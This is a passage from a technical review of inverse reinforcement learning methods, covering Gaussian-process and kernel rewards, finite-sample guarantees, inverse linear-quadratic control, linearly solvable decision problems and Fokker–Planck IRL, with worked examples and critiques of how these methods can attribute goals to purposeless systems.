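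Their main test scatters coloured objects over a 32 × 32 grid. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of one colour and within two cells of another, negative within three cells of the first colour only, and zero elsewhere. The inputs are based on the distance to the nearest object of each colour. With 16 paths of eight steps, or 128 observed actions on a grid of 1,024 cells, the algorithm learned rewards whose best policies performed as well as the best policy for the true reward. With 32 paths, it still performed well as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, although only two affected the reward. The learned rewards also worked on new grids with the objects in different places.

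The benefit of smoothness is clearer in a driving simulation where the expert drives as fast as possible but stays below twice the speed of traffic when a police vehicle is within two car lengths. On the road used for the demonstrations, the Gaussian process did only slightly better than earlier methods when distances were divided into ranges. On new roads it did much better, because the other methods had attached the reward to the wrong features.

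The algorithm was given the dynamics in all these tests, and in most of them the demonstrations came from the soft-optimal model it assumes. This match seems to matter little, since demonstrations by people gave similar results in the driving simulation. The choice of tasks matters more. Levine and colleagues deliberately used rewards that are hard for linear methods, and they expect linear methods to do about as well when good features are known. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, found that a linear reward needed fewer examples than a Gaussian process when suitable features were available.

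### Preference graphs

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) instead represents behaviour in each observed state as a two-layer graph, with the agent's best actions at the top and all other actions at the bottom. If an agent with five possible actions sometimes goes north and sometimes east in the same state, the graph contains a tie between north and east and six strict preferences, one for each of these two actions over each of the other three.

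Each action has its own Gaussian process for the reward. A strict preference for action a over action b has probability

Φ((Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))/(√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve and σ is a noise level. A tie makes large differences between the two Q values unlikely.

Qiao and Beling calculate Q by assuming that the agent keeps taking its observed best actions. Q is then a weighted sum of the rewards, and the problem of fitting the rewards for a given kernel is convex, so it has no false minima. The soft-optimal values in Levine and colleagues' method do not have this form. But Qiao and Beling's graph discards information. If the observer places every chosen action in the top layer, an agent that picks the first of two options 73 times in 100 looks indifferent between them, and the reward difference of 1.0 is lost.

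On small grids, Qiao and Beling learned rewards from a few recorded paths and tested them on 1,000 new problems. With these rewards, the learner reached the expert's goal more often than with rewards from Ng and Russell's linear method, especially when there were few observations, and its success rate varied less. In another test, a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley had to reverse up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. They divided the car's position and velocity into 120 states and used observations from only 60 of them. With the learned reward, a new controller still got the car out about as quickly as with the true reward.

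Inaccurate rewards can score well on both tests because many different rewards lead to the same goal. The results therefore support using smoothness to fill in rewards for unobserved states, but they are weak evidence of how accurate those rewards are.

### When the kernel measures the wrong similarity

The Binaryworld test, where a cell's reward depends on how many of nine cells are blue, breaks the assumption that similar inputs have similar rewards. With red coded as 0, blue as 1, and a length scale of 1 for each cell, a block with four blue cells has a correlation of 0.61 with the same block with one more blue cell, although their rewards are 1 and −1. Two blocks with four blue cells each, in entirely different positions, have equal rewards but a correlation of only 0.02. Separate length scales don't help, because all nine cells matter equally. A kernel that compared the number of blue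 cells would leave only ten different inputs, but choosing it requires knowing in advance that the reward depends on that number.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) try to learn from the demonstrations which states should count as similar. One set of Gaussian processes turns the original features into hidden ones, and another turns the hidden features into a reward. States with the same reward can therefore be close together in the hidden features even if they are far apart in the original ones. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the demonstrations, averaged approximately over possible hidden features. The bound includes a penalty for hidden features that depart from their prior without improving the fit.

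With 128 demonstrations of Binaryworld, the hidden features separated the good, bad and neutral cells into clusters. The ordinary and deep Gaussian processes both performed satisfactorily on the grid where the demonstrations took place, but the deep version was significantly better on new grids. An ordinary kernel can give good results where there are demonstrations but extrapolate badly, and the observer may not notice until the surroundings change.

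Jin and colleagues present their method as a way to learn complicated rewards from few demonstrations. Their results on coloured-object grids support a more modest claim, because the deep version's advantage over the ordinary one became obvious only as the number of demonstrations increased. The extra layer seems to improve the learned reward once there are enough data to shape the hidden features.

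### The cost of inverting the kernel matrix

Each round of fitting inverts K, which takes work proportional to m³. If every cell of a 32 × 32 grid is an inducing point, m is 1,024. Using only the visited cells, if there are at most 128, reduces this work by a factor of at least 512. But if the inducing points are the visited states, doubling the number of distinct states in the demonstrations multiplies the work by eight.

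With too few inducing points, the fitted reward cannot capture changes between them. Levine and colleagues point out that two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions. If the observer doesn't know where those regions are, the observer needs enough points to cover the range of features.

With m fixed, the remaining computation grows in proportion to the number of states, S. Jin and colleagues put it at order Sm², compared with S³ when every state is an inducing point. Li and Burdick also use a small set of supporting states, but they put the Gaussian process on a function from which they calculate both rewards and long-run values. These techniques reduce computation but not the number of demonstrations needed.

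### Posterior uncertainty and guarantees

The posterior is the distribution of rewards after taking the data into account. Its standard deviation depends on the prior, so it may not reflect how accurate the estimate is. In the river example with a length scale of 3 km, the estimated reward 1 km away is 0.90 ± 0.39. If that patch floods and its true reward is −1, the estimate is wrong by nearly five standard deviations. For a given kernel, the variance formula doesn't include the rewards, so surprising values widen the interval only if they change the fitted kernel.

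When the data are behaviour instead of rewards, the variance can also fail to reflect how hard the reward is to learn. Qiao and Beling's formula calculates the variance at a new state from the positions of the observed states, the kernel and one noise level. If those stay the same, it gives the same answer for an agent that chooses its first option 73% of the time and for one that does so 99% of the time, although the second agent's reward is much harder to learn. Levine and colleagues predict with only the mean, though they suggest that the variance could identify states where the expert should give more demonstrations, or help a cautious learner avoid states whose rewards are uncertain. Jin and colleagues also use single best estimates for prediction, because the full calculation is too slow.

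If behaviour doesn't respond to some change in the reward, the prior alone decides that part of the answer.

A 95% posterior interval contains the true value 95% of the time if rewards are distributed according to the prior. A finite-sample guarantee is stronger because it holds for every problem that meets its conditions, even the least favourable one, and its probability refers only to the random sampling of the data.

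### A guarantee for continuous states

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) prove what they believe to be the first such guarantee for continuous states. In the basic version, the state is a number between −1 and 1, such as a position along a track. The learner knows the expert's policy but not the dynamics. It can choose any state and action and observe a random next state, so its samples are transitions, as in Metelli and colleagues' work. It succeeds if it finds a reward, not necessarily the expert's own, under which the expert's action is strictly best in every state.

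The method represents functions as sums of basis functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as sines and cosines of increasing frequency. The basis is orthonormal, which means that the integral of each function's square is 1 and the integral of the product of any two different functions is 0. The probability density of moving from s to s′ under action a is

Pₐ(s′ | s) = Σᵢⱼ Zᵢⱼ φᵢ(s′) φⱼ(s),

with a separate table of coefficients Z for each action.

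Dexter and colleagues prove that if any reward explains the policy, some sum of the same basis functions does too. The rest of the original reward averages to zero over the possible next states, whatever the agent does. Suppose an animal's movements scatter it over a kilometre of river. A reward that alternates between good and bad every ten metres then has nearly the same average wherever the animal heads, so it barely affects the best policy.

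The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each action, draw N starting states at random and observe one transition from each.
2. Estimate each Zᵢⱼ as twice the average of φᵢ(s′)φⱼ(s), where the factor of 2 is the length of the interval. Keep the coefficients for the first m basis functions and set the rest to zero. This is called truncation.
3. From these tables, calculate how much better the expert's action is in the long run than each alternative. For any state, this advantage is a weighted sum of the reward's coefficients.
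4. Use a linear programme to find the reward with the smallest total of absolute coefficients whose advantage is at least 1 at every point on a fine grid of states.

This is Ng and Russell's condition for optimality, written for coefficients instead of states. The theorem requires three things. First, some reward whose coefficients sum to 1 in absolute value must give the expert's action a positive advantage everywhere, with a margin κ left after allowing for changes between grid points. Second, the absolute values in each row of Z must sum to at most some Δ below 1/(2γ). Third, the rows of the coefficients lost to truncation must sum to at most κ(½ − γΔ)²/8 in absolute value.

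The reward is then correct with probability at least 1 − δ if each action has

N ≥ 512/(κ²(½ − γΔ)⁴) × m² ln(2m²A/δ)

transitions. The dependence on m matches Komanduru and Honorio's result for a finite number of states, with basis functions taking the place of states. A smooth problem that needs ten functions is therefore about as hard, by this measure, as a problem with ten states. The constants are very large, however. With γ = 0.2, Δ = 1.25, κ = 0.1, three actions and m = 10, the formula gives about 12 billion transitions per action for 95% probability.

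The second condition is also restrictive, because it requires γ to be below one half if the orthonormal basis includes a constant function, as sine and cosine bases normally do. The constant's own coefficient in Z is then exactly 1, since the probabilities of all next states add up to 1, and so Δ is at least 1. With γ this low, the agent can hardly plan ahead. A constant reward has no effect on the best policy, so a revised proof might avoid this restriction.

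Dexter and colleagues tested the algorithm on random polynomial dynamics with γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45, which violate the condition. The algorithm still worked, and its failure rate fell with N/m², as the formula predicts. They also confirmed that problems with smaller margins need many more samples. The scaling therefore seems more reliable than the constants or the exact conditions.

### What has to be smooth

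This theorem requires smooth dynamics rather than a smooth reward. For a basis of sines and cosines, Dexter and colleagues limit how sharply the transition density can vary with the starting state and the next state, using three derivatives in each. The coefficients then shrink quickly, and m needs to grow only as one over the square root of the permitted truncation error. With Δ below 1/(4γ), the sample size is of order 1/κ³, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the margin κ requires about eight times as many transitions.

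The theorem doesn't cover exactly deterministic motion, which has no transition density, but deterministic dynamics are the most favourable case for the fast-rate theorem for linear rewards. Random dynamics simplify the problem for Dexter and colleagues by making fine detail in the reward irrelevant, but that detail may matter under other dynamics. For example, if the animal learns to place its steps to within ten metres, a learned reward that leaves out the ten-metre pattern will predict its behaviour badly.

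With several state variables, the number of basis functions again grows exponentially. Ten basis functions for each of six variables make a million combinations, so m² is 10¹². Dexter and colleagues avoid this when the variables fall into small groups that move independently of one another under each action, because they can solve each group separately and add up the rewards. Three groups of two variables need 100 functions each, so m² is 10,000 per group. They cite evidence that people divide complicated tasks in a similar way, but say it is unclear how limiting the assumption would be in other applications.

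### Kernel results from 2025 and 2026

Kernel rewards have also been used in mean-field games, in which each of a large number of agents responds to the average behaviour of the rest. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, let the reward be any function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains weighted sums of a kernel's bumps and their limits. They recast the problem as maximising a likelihood and solve it by gradient ascent. In a traffic game where drivers' preferences reverse from one state to another, the error in the recovered policy was less than a tenth as large with the kernel reward as with a linear reward that had a similar number of parameters. Such a reversal is hard to reproduce with a linear reward, so the comparison mainly shows how much error misspecification can cause. *Maximum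 Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the same kind of reward class and shows that it includes linear rewards as a special case. Both papers widen the range of rewards that can be represented and show how to compute them, but they leave open how many demonstrations a kernel reward needs.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies sample counts for a different problem, in which the learner explores without a reward and later has to plan for one it is given. The samples are the learner's own interactions, and it doesn't have to infer anything from an expert.

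That work also uses Mercer's theorem, by which a kernel is equivalent to a list of features that is usually infinite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n theorem for linear rewards cannot be applied directly to infinitely many features. The total information in a run is finite, so the information about the weakest directions approaches zero, and the minimum sample size, which is proportional to 1/λ, becomes infinite. A kernel version would need a penalty on large weights and a bound that counts only the directions to which behaviour responds strongly.

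The closest existing guarantee may be the one for GenPQR, whose regressions could use a kernel. The long-run values would then have to be smooth, and the guarantee's condition on rare actions would still apply.

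## The case for using the known form of the dynamics

A kernel encodes only the assumption that similar states have similar rewards. Someone observing a machine, and sometimes an animal, may know much more, such as how a push changes the system's state or how the system would move without one. This knowledge can reduce reward learning to a small calculation that, in the simplest case, needs only one exact observation.

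### Linear dynamics and quadratic cost

Kalman's 1964 problem is the standard example. Let the state x be the distance from a target, and let the control u change it to x′ = x + u. The cost of each step is qx² + u², which penalises both distance from the target and effort. Multiplying the cost by a positive constant doesn't change behaviour, so the observer can fix the weight on effort at 1 and only has to find q.

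Suppose the total future cost from state x is px², for some number p. The agent chooses u to minimise u² + p(x + u)². The minimum is at u = −Kx, where K = p/(1 + p), so the agent removes the same fraction K of the distance at every step. Control theorists call K the feedback gain. Putting this control back into the total cost gives p = q + p/(1 + p). The observer sees K and runs the calculation backwards:

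p = K/(1 − K),

q = p²/(1 + p) = K²/(1 − K).

If an agent starts 10 metres from the target and moves 6 metres towards it, the gain K is 0.60 and q is 0.9. A gain of 0.618 would give q = 1. Even though the agent is strictly optimal, the size of its movement reveals how it trades distance against effort, because the control is continuous. If it had only two discrete actions, its choices would reveal only which action is better.

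In the formula, q rises steeply as the gain K approaches 1, from 8.1 at K = 0.90 to 10.6 at K = 0.92. An agent with a large q already covers nearly the whole distance in one step, so raising q further hardly changes what it does.

This affects the amount of data needed once there is noise. Suppose random disturbances also move the state, and the observer records only positions. Regressing each position on the previous one estimates 1 − K, with a large-sample standard error of √((1 − (1 − K)²)/N) for N transitions. Estimating the gain K with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 8,400 transitions if K is 0.6 and only slightly more, about 9,900, if K is 0.9. But estimating q with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 2,900 transitions if K is 0.6 and 14,800 if K is 0.9, about five times as many.

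More data doesn't correct errors in the assumed dynamics. If a unit of control moves the state by b units, then q = K²/(1 − bK). With K = 0.9 and b = 0.9, q is 4.3, but an observer who assumes that b = 1 would estimate 8.1.

A more basic problem is that the formula also works for systems without a purpose. Suppose a cup of coffee loses 60% of its excess heat every half hour. The difference x between its temperature and the room's follows x′ = 0.4x, like the state of an agent with K = 0.6. The calculation returns q = 0.9 and fits the temperatures perfectly. Any system that closes a fixed fraction of its distance to a resting point at each step will give a positive q. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the system is pursuing anything, although overshooting would count against the model, because K would then be above 1.

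The mistake is assuming that the coffee would stay hot if left alone. An observer who knows that coffee cools by itself would write x′ = 0.4x + u, find that u is always zero, and conclude that q is zero. Both models fit the data equally well, so the observer has to learn how the uncontrolled system behaves from another source, such as an experiment or physics.

### When the gain leaves the cost ambiguous

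With several state variables, a table of weights Q replaces q, and the gain becomes a table too. In *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023), Zhang and Ringh study this problem over a long horizon, with known dynamics and a fixed cost of control. They prove that the gain determines Q if there are as many independent controls as state variables. If there are fewer controls, and Q penalizes every departure from the target, there are always other choices of Q that produce exactly the same gain. Many machines have fewer controls than state variables, since a motor at a joint supplies one control while the state includes both the joint's angle and its velocity.

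One example shows where the ambiguity comes from. Let y be a position, v a velocity and u the agent's control input, with y′ = y + v and v′ = v + u, and let the cost at each step be y² + u². Adding α(v² + 2vy) to this cost leaves the gain unchanged for small positive α, because v² + 2vy equals y′² − y². Summed over a run, these differences cancel except for the first and last positions, so they add nothing to the average cost of a long run. No amount of further observation of the same system can determine α. But if the observer knows that the cost contains no product of position and velocity, α must be zero.

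Even when Q is ambiguous, an observer can learn the gain, which is all they need to predict the agent under the same dynamics. Zhang and Ringh's method recovers the gain from noisy recordings of the state alone, without the controls. The equation that links Q to the long-run costs is nonlinear, which would make a direct search unreliable. Zhang and Ringh therefore replace it with an inequality whose solutions form a convex set, then search that set for the point that least violates the original equation.

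With one state variable, the inequality is q ≥ p²/(1 + p). Suppose that, after the observer subtracts the known noise, the average squared distance falls to 16% of its previous value at each step. The method then minimises

q − 0.84p

subject to the inequality. The minimum is at p = 1.5 and q = 0.9, which gives K = 0.6 again. The data enter only through averages of squares and products, so the calculation is no larger for 50,000 trajectories than for 100, and it has no false minima.

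Zhang and Ringh prove that the estimated gain converges to the true one as trajectories accumulate. The proof requires the observer to know the dynamics and the size of both the disturbances and the measurement errors. They measured the rate of convergence by simulating a patient who turns a damped crank to place a pointer on a screen, in 100 batches of 50,000 trajectories of 120 steps each. The average error in the gain fell as n^(−0.49) for n trajectories, close to the usual 1/√n, which they suspect is the true rate but have not proved. The crank has one control and two state variables, and the simulated patient's cost function penalized every departure from the target, so even unlimited trajectories would not have been enough to determine that cost function.

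The cost of control may also be unknown. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the gain's changes over time determine this cost, if the running and final costs of the state are known. One necessary condition is that no control duplicates another. If two motors have the same effect on a joint, for example, the observer cannot find a unique cost for each.

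They also start from conditions that a gain must meet to be optimal for at least one quadratic cost. If the controls push each coordinate directly, the gain table must have real eigenvalues, which rules out spiralling motion. The coffee meets this condition, but a leaf circling inwards in an eddy does not, so an observer who treats the leaf as an agent of this kind will find that no quadratic cost fits.

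### A rank test on part of a trajectory

An observer often sees only part of a run. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) shows how long the recording has to be when the agent's cost is a weighted sum of candidate features and the observer knows the dynamics, which may be nonlinear.

The agent that starts 10 metres away illustrates the idea. It moves 6 metres, which leaves it at 4, and then 2.4 metres, which leaves it at 1.6. Suppose it had moved slightly less the first time and made up for it the second time. It would still have ended at 1.6, so nothing later would change. The small change would save effort at a rate of 2 × 6 on the first move, cost 2 × 2.4 in effort on the second, and add 2q × 4 for the greater distance in between. On an optimal path, these effects must cancel:

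2 × 6 = 2 × 2.4 + 2q × 4,

so q is 0.9. Two movements are enough, without knowing how long the run lasts or what happens next.

The observer cannot always cancel the effect on later steps within a short recording. Jin, Kulić and colleagues therefore add one unknown for each state variable, representing how strongly the cost after the recording depends on that variable's last recorded value. With d candidate features and k state variables, there are d + k unknowns, and each recorded control gives one linear equation in them. They call the matrix of these equations' coefficients the recovery matrix. Its rank is the number of independent equations.

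The equations still hold when every unknown is multiplied by the same constant, so the weights are unique up to scale when the rank is d + k − 1. A lower rank means either the recording contains too little information or two different costs explain the whole trajectory. Recording more steps can help only in the first case. If the rank is d + k, no set of weights satisfies all the equations, which suggests the list of features is incomplete. The agent above has two features, distance and effort, and one state variable, so the required rank is 2.

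Measurement errors complicate the test because they make almost every set of equations independent. If the observer records the middle position as 4.2 instead of 4, the estimate of q falls from 0.9 to 0.76. Jin, Kulić and colleagues therefore check the matrix's two smallest singular values, which measure how close it is to losing rank, and stop recording when their ratio reaches a chosen threshold.

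One test of this method used a simulated robot arm with two joints, whose cost was 0.6 times one joint's squared torque plus 0.4 times the other's. A whole movement took 2,000 steps. With the threshold set to 100, the method needed an average of 65 steps at the lowest noise level and 289 at the highest, with an average error in the weights of no more than 0.2%. Without noise, three steps could in principle be enough. Adding four irrelevant features at the middle noise level raised the average number of steps from 101 to 414 and the average error from 0.17% to 0.32%.

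A separate test on a linear system compared the new method with an older one that ignores the cost after the recording ends. The older method needed about 25 steps when the recording started at the first step and about 60 when it started at the third, because the early steps were the most informative. The new method needed about 20 steps in both cases.

These are strong results for a single partial trajectory, but they assume that the agent is optimal and that the feature list includes everything it cares about. The rank test can detect a missing feature, but it can't detect that a system has no goal. Cooling coffee would pass it, since temperatures of 10, 4, 1.6 and 0.64 degrees above the room's give q = 0.9 whichever part of the sequence the observer uses.

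### Paying to depart from passive dynamics

The coffee example shows the importance of knowing what a system does without control. Linearly solvable decision problems, which Emanuel Todorov introduced in 2006, build this knowledge into the cost. The passive dynamics p(s′ | s) give the probability of each next state if the agent does nothing. The agent can replace them with any other probabilities π(s′ | s) over the states that it could reach passively, but it pays the average of log(π/p). With β = 1, the value of a state and the agent's best choice are

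V(s) = r(s) + log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(V(s′)),

π(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) exp(V(s′)) / (the sum in the first equation).

If we write z for exp(V), the first equation becomes z(s) = exp(r(s)) × (the passive average of z over next states). This equation is linear in z, so a computer can find the values by solving linear equations instead of searching for the best action in every state.

The inverse problem is even simpler. Taking the logarithm of the second equation and substituting the first gives

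r(s) = log(π(s′ | s)/p(s′ | s)) + V(s) − V(s′).

The observer can estimate V by choosing the values that make the recorded transitions most likely. The log-likelihood of a transition is V(s′) minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, plus a constant, so every local maximum is a global maximum. *Inverse optimal control with linearly-solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) estimates V this way. The observer can then use the formula to compute the reward from V without solving the forward problem.

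The form also reduces the number of unknowns. Ten states that all lead to one another have 90 free transition probabilities, but if the passive dynamics are known, nine differences in value determine all of them. The observer can therefore learn from fewer transitions, and can also test the form, because nine differences in value can rarely reproduce 90 arbitrary probabilities.

For continuous motion, the penalty for departing from the passive dynamics can be the same as a quadratic penalty on control. If a disturbance has variance σ², the rule above gives a penalty of u²/(2σ²) for shifting its average by u. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) use a similar model for inverse reinforcement learning. In their model, the system has its own passive motion, control and noise enter in the same way, and the cost function has one term for the state and one for squared control. Their algorithm, which converged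 in preliminary simulations, compares the observed paths with a set of sampled paths and repeatedly adds to that set the path that would be best under its current estimate of the cost function.

The learned reward depends on the assumed passive dynamics, p. Suppose a leaf on a river moves one metre downstream in 73% of steps and one metre upstream in the rest. An observer who assumes that an uncontrolled leaf is equally likely to go either way will find an exact fit, with a reward of −0.12 for every step until the leaf reaches the sea. The leaf then appears to be trying to reach the sea quickly. If the observer had measured the current and included it in p, the ratio π/p of observed to passive transition probabilities would be 1 everywhere, and the observer would infer no reward.

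### Worms and guppies

Two groups of biologists and statisticians have used linearly solvable problems to study animals. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues applied the method to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Worms raised at a constant temperature with food later seek that temperature, while starved worms avoid it. The researchers recorded worms moving on a surface that was warmer at one end and estimated how much the worms valued different combinations of temperature and its rate of change.

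For fed worms, both temperature and its rate of change mattered, and the estimated values suggested two strategies: moving efficiently towards a particular temperature, and moving along a line of constant temperature, which biologists had already observed. Starved worms seemed to use temperature but not its rate of change. Yamaguchi and colleagues also applied the method to worms without certain temperature-sensing neurons, to investigate how the nervous system produces these strategies.

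The agreement with known behaviour is encouraging, and two state variables are few enough to learn a smooth value function from tracks of real animals. But a worm tends to keep moving in the same direction. If the passive dynamics understate this tendency, part of it will appear as a preference for particular rates of temperature change.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020) estimated the costs behind the movements of animal groups, using smooth basis functions and a prior. Models of flocks and shoals usually start instead from rules that the researcher chooses, such as turning to match one's neighbours. Schafer and colleagues first simulated particles that follow known rules and recovered the true costs. They then analysed captive guppies and found that the fish valued moving together more than heading for shelter.

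The simulation supports the calculation when the assumed form of the dynamics is correct. Nobody knows the guppies' true costs, and the fish may also move together because they respond to the same light or noise. Unless the passive dynamics or the state include these influences, their effects will appear in the inferred costs as a preference for company.

### Reading a reward from a neural circuit

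In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (2021), Chalk, Tkačik and Marre apply inverse reinforcement learning to recurrent networks, whose neurons feed signals back to one another. They assume that each neuron's responses are optimised to drive the network towards rewarded states. Earlier models started from a guess about a circuit's function and compared the ideal circuit with recordings. Here, the observer tries to infer the function from the recordings.

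One can derive the main formula for a simplified network of m neurons, each either on or off, that update one at a time in random order. Suppose the network is in state s and neuron i is about to update. Let πᵢ(s) be the probability that the neuron keeps its setting, and pᵢ(s) the probability that it would do so by default, for example if it fired at its average rate regardless of the other neurons. As before, the penalty for departing from the default is the average log-ratio.

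Let Wᵢ(s) be the logarithm of the default average of exp(V) over the two states that neuron i could produce. Keeping the present setting leaves the network in s, so the rule for the best choice gives

log(πᵢ(s)/pᵢ(s)) = V(s) − Wᵢ(s).

Over a long run without discounting, the value of a state is

V(s) = r(s) − ρ + (the average of Wᵢ(s) over neurons),

where ρ is the long-run average of reward minus cost. Putting the two together removes both V and W:

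r(s) = ρ + (1/m) Σᵢ log(πᵢ(s)/pᵢ(s)).

A state has a high reward if the neurons are more likely to stay in it than they would be by default. Suppose two neurons each copy the other 90% of the time, compared with 50% by default. When they agree, the log-ratio is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. When they disagree, it is log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The reward is therefore 2.2 higher for agreement than for disagreement.

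The formula requires no simulation or search, but it does require the probability πᵢ(s) for every state. Twenty neurons have about a million joint states, and a recording will not visit most of them. However, if each neuron responds to a weighted sum of the others' activity, about 400 weights determine all these probabilities and therefore the whole reward. If the assumed form of the responses is wrong, it would distort the reward most in the states that the network rarely visits.

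Chalk and colleagues tested the approach on simulated networks, where they knew the reward. They also show how to use an inferred reward to predict how a circuit should change its responses to keep performing the same function when its inputs or connections change. This could eventually allow an experimental test, such as comparing the prediction with what a circuit does after some of its cells die.

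A reward that depends only on the state can't explain every network's behaviour. If neuron A copies neuron B while B does the opposite of A, the pair cycles through its four states. For such a reward to explain this, the differences in V around the cycle would have to add up to zero, but they add up to −8.8. The formula would still return a number for each state, so an observer should check that the differences around cycles add up to zero before interpreting the result. Passing this check doesn't show that the network has a function, because standard models of magnets, in which atoms tend to align with their neighbours, satisfy the same equations.

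### Fokker–Planck inverse reinforcement learning

All these methods need the observer to know either the dynamics or the passive dynamics. *FP-IRL* (Huang, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023; revised October 2025) instead tries to learn the reward, the dynamics and the policy together from trajectories, by assuming that a particular physical law governs the motion.

They combine the state and action into one list of numbers x = (s, a), and assume that x changes in two ways. It drifts downhill on some landscape ψ(x), called the potential, and it diffuses, meaning that random disturbances spread it out. If many agents move in this way, the density p(x) of agents at each point follows the Fokker–Planck equation,

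∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇ψ) + β∇²p.

The first term on the right moves the density towards lower potential, and the second spreads it out. Over time, the density settles into a steady state proportional to exp(−ψ/β). This state minimises the free energy, which is the average potential minus β times the entropy.

Huang and colleagues notice the resemblance to a soft-optimal agent, which maximises average reward plus β times entropy. They conjecture that the potential is the negative of the long-run value, ψ(s, a) = −Q(s, a). If so, the rest follows in a few steps:

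1. Estimate the density of agents at several times, and find the ψ and β that make the equation hold as closely as possible.
2. Set Q = −ψ. The policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β).
3. Calculate the dynamics. After a short time Δt, the next x has a bell-shaped distribution around x − ∇ψ(x)Δt, with a variance of 2βΔt in each direction.
4. Calculate the reward as Q(x) minus γ times the average of Q over the next x.

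Only the first step involves fitting. Huang and colleagues write ψ as a weighted sum of smooth basis functions, multiply the equation by a set of test functions and integrate. The errors are then linear in the unknown weights, so ordinary least squares can find the weights, and a statistical test removes terms that contribute little. The algorithm never solves a forward reinforcement learning problem, so it needs less computation than methods that solve one in every round.

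#### The conjecture

The argument for ψ = −Q is an analogy supported by one matching formula, the exponential policy, and it may not hold in general. The Fokker–Planck form requires both the state and the action to drift uphill on the same Q. But in a Markov decision process, the environment determines how states change, and it needn't push an agent towards states the agent values. For example, a river can carry a swimmer towards a waterfall regardless of the swimmer's reward.

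The second and third steps are also in tension. A policy that depends only on the current state draws a new action each time, regardless of the previous one. But if x moves only a little in a short time, the next action has to be close to the previous one. Huang and colleagues also use the ordinary long-run value in the last step, without the entropy bonus that a soft-optimal agent's Q would include.

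Where the density p(x) has already settled, the conjecture implies that it is proportional to exp(Q/β). The value Q of a state and action is therefore β log p(x) plus a constant, where p(x) measures how often the agents are there.

#### The tests

In the synthetic test, Huang and colleagues chose a value function of two state variables and two action variables and used it to generate the dynamics, policy and reward. They recovered the value function from the changing density. Refining the grid from 5 to 17 points per variable reduced the errors, and on the finest grid the inferred value and reward functions were close to the true ones. The simulated densities approached the true ones over time, though the early, changing part of the motion was much harder to predict.

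This shows that the fitting step works, but the test cannot support the conjecture, because the researchers generated the data by assuming the conjecture was true. We can also learn little from it about sample size, because they calculated the densities directly from the model instead of estimating them from a finite number of trajectories. A grid of 17 points in each of four variables has 83,521 points. With an average of ten observations per point, an observer would need about 835,000 observations at each time used in the fit, unless smoothing reduced the number.

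The 2023 version also analysed 1,332 breast cancer cells over 361 time steps. A chemical that attracts the cells was more concentrated on the left. Huang and colleagues used the two components of velocity as the state and the activity of two signalling proteins, ERK and Akt, as the action. The inferred reward was high for moving quickly to the left, as expected, and also for some vertical movement. The inferred policy kept Akt low when a cell was moving quickly to the left. But if the value is close to the logarithm of frequency, a high value for leftward movement may mostly reflect how often the cells moved left. The Akt result is more informative as a description of how the protein's activity and the cells' movement are associated, though it doesn't show that the cells regulate Akt to achieve anything.

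In the revised abstract, Huang and colleagues report results on synthetic benchmarks and on a modified version of Mountain Car, the weak-car problem that Qiao and Beling also used. They say the method recovers the agent's incentives accurately and is computationally efficient, but they still call the link between rewards and free energy a conjecture. The ordinary Mountain Car would not fit the equation, because a car's position changes at a rate set by its velocity, and in a valley this cannot be downhill motion on any single landscape of position and velocity. Success on the modified problem therefore gives limited support for using the method on systems with momentum.

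#### Drift without a goal

A general result in physics makes it clear why a potential is weak evidence of a reward. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) writes the drift of a randomly disturbed system with a steady density p as

drift = Γ∇log p − C∇log p,

where Γ measures the strength of the disturbances and C produces circulation along lines of equal density. The first part always points towards more probable states. Any such system, living or not, will therefore seem to seek out the states where it is usually found. A grain of dust on a spring, jostled by water molecules, satisfies Huang and colleagues' equation exactly. If its potential is x²/4, with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and steps of 0.1, the method assigns it a reward of −0.047x² plus a constant. With γ = 0.5, the reward is about three times as steep, and nothing about the grain determines which discount factor is right.

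The circulating part causes a different error. A leaf in an eddy may circle once a minute or once an hour and have the same steady density. A method that allows only downhill drift gives the same potential in both cases and misses the rotation, so it can predict where the leaf will usually be but not where it will go next. Huang and colleagues also note that states and actions must be continuous, that coarse grids give poor results, and that the present version does not suit agents that interact.

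### Learning rewards and dynamics without the physics

An observer can also estimate rewards and dynamics together without a physical law. Herman, Gindele and colleagues do this in *Inverse reinforcement learning with simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics* (2016). Other methods, such as Zeng and colleagues', first fit the dynamics to recorded transitions and then look for a reward. Herman and colleagues instead maximise the probability of everything in the recordings at once. For each step, the log-likelihood is

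log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a),

where P is the estimated dynamics, and π is the policy that would be best given both the reward and P. The dynamics appear in both terms, so the agent's choices contain information about them as well as the transitions.

For example, suppose an agent chooses between staying where it is, which is worth 0, and crossing a bridge. Reaching the other side is worth 1, and falling is worth −3. If β = 1 and the agent crosses 27% of the time, crossing must be worth 1.0 less than staying, which implies a 50% chance of falling. The observer can work this out without seeing how any crossing ends. This is useful because the agent usually stays, which makes data on the bridge scarce.

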